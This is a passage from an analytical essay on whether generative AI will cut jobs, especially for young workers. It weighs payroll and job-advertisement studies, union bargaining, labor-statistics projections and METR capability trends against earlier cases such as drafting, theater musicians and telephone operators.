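According to Autor and Thompson's theory, described earlier, a job should require more expertise and pay better once machines take over its easier tasks. The payroll data show little sign of this so far. Base pay has changed about as much in exposed occupations as in others, and starting pay for young workers shows no obvious relationship with exposure. If employers had become much more demanding about the beginners they still hired, starting pay would probably have risen.

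Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest two other possible reasons for the flat pay. AI may be taking over both easy and difficult tasks, with opposite effects on wages, or wages may be slow to adjust. Their figures also leave out bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of pay in some exposed jobs.

Job advertisements should show more directly what employers want. *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce* (Popa, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) examines words describing skills in 157,552 English-language advertisements from 2018 to 2025. Terms such as "prompt engineering" became much more common after 2021, while "data entry" and "manual coding" became less common. The decline of "data entry" resembles the disappearance of tracing from the drafter's work.

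But this is weak evidence that jobs have become harder to enter. The researchers combined 12 public datasets with another source of international job advertisements. Several of these datasets contain only AI or data jobs, and one general American dataset covers only 2019. AI skills could therefore appear to spread because the mix of datasets changed from year to year, even if no employer changed its requirements. The study's five skill groups also don't include degrees or years of experience.

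Popa and colleagues cite a study of millions of job advertisements that found the opposite for education, with more mentions of AI skills and fewer degree requirements. But many companies that dropped degree requirements kept hiring much the same kinds of people, so a change in advertisements may not mean a change in hiring. A better test would compare advertisements for the same job at similar employers before and after some of them began using AI, and then check whom they hired.

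Experience may be the job requirement to watch. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguished knowledge that people can write down and teach from knowledge they acquire through practice. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that depend heavily on written knowledge, but this link disappeared when the researchers adjusted for college education. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that depend on practice, and that result held after the same adjustment. Students can earn a degree before anyone hires them, but they usually need a job to gain several years of experience.

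AI could also make beginners more attractive to employers. Popa and colleagues cite research in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer service staff at one large company by about 15 percent, with the biggest gains among newer employees. An employer could respond by hiring more beginners, because they need less help, or by hiring fewer, because each one handles more calls. If AI caused the fall in youth hiring, the second response has probably been more common in exposed occupations.

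### Bargaining over payment and jobs

The musicians' union won lasting payments on records but could not save the theater orchestras. Its AI terms for films likewise require studios to pay musicians but not to hire more of them. Session singers' right to refuse a digital copy of their voice may preserve some work, though a singer can also sell permission to make one.

Few knowledge workers can demand payment in this way. A recording has a known performer, and musicians already had contracts that covered its reuse. Customer service workers may have written thousands of answers that help train a chatbot, but their employer usually owns those answers and nobody counts how often the chatbot uses them. Many of these workers also have no union to bargain for them.

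Bargaining also does little for people not yet hired. Even if a union persuades an employer not to dismiss current staff, the employer could still shrink its workforce by not replacing those who leave. To protect beginners, an agreement would have to require a set number of trainees or new positions. Musicians' unions won such promises from theaters and radio stations but later lost them. There is no good evidence yet on whether similar promises would last longer in offices that use AI.

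### How official projections treat AI

The Bureau of Labor Statistics accounts for AI in its employment projections with the same method it used to forecast the number of drafters. If analysts expect AI to reduce the need for an occupation, they lower that occupation's projected share of an industry's workers. They can also raise the share for an occupation whose workers they expect to build or manage AI systems.

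Suppose an industry employs 1,000,000 people, of whom 50,000, or 5 percent, answer customers' questions. The Bureau expects the industry to grow by 6 percent and AI to reduce the share to 4.5 percent. The projection is then:

1,060,000 × 0.045 = 47,700

Industry growth offsets more than half of AI's effect, so the occupation loses only about 5 percent of its jobs. If AI instead reduced the share to 2.5 percent, 26,500 jobs would remain. The result depends much more on the analysts' judgment about AI than on their forecast for the industry.

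The Bureau generally assumes that employers will adopt new technology gradually, as they usually have in the past. This assumption worked fairly well in its forecast of drafter employment for 1995 but not in the one for 2000, and it would have failed badly for theater musicians.

The Bureau's projections also assume an economy close to full employment in the final year, so they can show employment moving between occupations but can't predict mass unemployment. Its projected 3 percent growth in total employment from 2025 to 2035 is therefore not independent evidence that AI will leave enough work for everyone.

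### Where the comparison may break down

The two historical occupations were small. Fewer than 20,000 theater musicians paid the union's tax in 1928–29, and the country never had more than a few hundred thousand drafters in the years of the Bureau counts used here. Even telephone operating, a major employer of young women, accounted for about 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women in 1920. By contrast, more than half of the young workers in the payroll sample were in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. If AI reduced hiring in all these occupations at once, young people would find it much harder to move into similar work than did the women whom telephone companies no longer hired.

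Exposure is also highest among people with a lot of schooling. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has a workforce that is more than 35 percent college graduates. A graduate who leaves exposed work may therefore have to take a job that makes little use of the degree. Beginners in music and drafting could turn to schools when paid training disappeared. But schools mainly teach the written knowledge that AI handles well, so more schooling may be a less reliable way into a profession this time.

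Workers without degrees are also at risk. In occupations with few graduates, employment diverged between work more and less exposed to AI. This happened for people up to age 30, not only the youngest group, so experience may protect these workers less.

AI is improving much faster than CAD did. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks a model completes about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of them in software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 they had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

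If this rate continued for two years, the time it takes to earn an associate's degree in drafting, the horizon would grow about a hundredfold. Nobody knows whether it will continue, but students can no longer assume that the software they learn at the start of a course will resemble the software in use at the end. Drafters, by contrast, had years to move from the board to the screen, and their first CAD systems remained useful for a long time.

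Even specialists have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalls predicting in January that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. At the time of the forecast, the best model had a horizon of about five hours. Another model soon reached about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too low. These measurements are rough; the 95 percent confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

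A model with a horizon of 27 hours fails about half of the tasks of that length, and most jobs include work that is harder to check than software, so the figure doesn't mean that the model can replace someone for three working days. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model more easily when a computer can check its answers, so progress in programming may not carry over to jobs that depend on judgment.

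The pace still makes the employment studies less informative about the future. The French hiring figures end in March 2026 and the American payroll figures in June. At the reported rate, time horizons would have grown about 2.6-fold between June and November. A finding of small effects may be accurate for the models firms were using then but provide little evidence about the newest ones.

The most important difference from the earlier cases could be AI's ability to take on new tasks. Recorded soundtracks replaced theater orchestras but couldn't do other kinds of work. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators moved into secretarial and restaurant work, partly because switching machines couldn't do those jobs. A general-purpose AI model might learn a new office task as soon as a firm creates it. People would then have to rely on tasks that customers want a person to do, that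 the law requires a person to do, or that AI still does badly.

### The case for continuity

The best argument that AI will follow the earlier pattern begins with human adaptability. Brynjolfsson and colleagues observe that in earlier waves of technology, this adaptability led to continued employment and rising real wages. Workers needed only enough tasks that machines could not do well, and economies kept producing those. Bessen's finding that automation has almost never eliminated a whole occupation supports this view.

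The evidence so far fits the earlier patterns. Total employment has not collapsed in the United States, Canada or France, and Aghion and colleagues found that French firms grew after adopting AI. In *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Rogelberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI is even expanding the offshore call center industry, which many people expected it to shrink. Most firms are still working out how to use AI, which should give workers and schools time to adjust.

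Firms that adopt AI may grow by taking customers from competitors that then cut jobs, so their growth doesn't show what happens to total employment. Slok's call center example conflicts with the worldwide decline that Revelio Labs found. Offshore call centers might be growing by taking work from those in richer countries, in which case AI has not necessarily increased the total amount of work.

Whether jobs survive also depends partly on lower prices, because cheaper services can attract enough new customers to preserve them. The French firms that Genre and Parpais describe expect higher productivity over the next three years but no significant fall in their selling prices. If output per worker rose by 10 percent while prices and sales stayed the same, these firms would need about 9 percent fewer workers. The firms themselves expect a moderately negative effect on employment. They may be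 wrong about prices, since competitors could force them to pass their savings on to customers.

### The case against continuity

The opposing argument is that earlier machines left people with new work only because each machine could do a narrow range of tasks. The French Treasury acknowledges that new jobs eventually replaced those lost in past technological revolutions, but it warns that AI agents, which can carry out long sequences of tasks, and AI that works in the physical world could change this. If AI can also do the new jobs, past job creation is a poor guide to its effects.

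This argument holds even if people still do some things better than AI. An employer might choose AI for a new task because it is cheaper or available immediately, even if a trained person would eventually do the work better. The simulations in *Displacement Is Endogenous* likewise produced a large rise in unemployment even though people still did most of the work.

This case is weakest where it moves from what AI can do in tests to what employers will let it do. Someone has to check its work, take responsibility for mistakes and give it the information it needs. These requirements slowed CAD, and the French survey suggests that they are slowing generative AI. But some may not last. A model that can plan a project, check its own output and request missing information could do part of the reorganizing that firms now find difficult.

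The evidence so far suggests that the speed of total job losses fits earlier patterns, but it can't show whether people or AI will do most of the new work. If employers began giving most new tasks to AI, experienced workers in exposed occupations should eventually lose ground too, because firms would have less reason to move them into new roles. As of June 2026, American payroll data did not show this happening.
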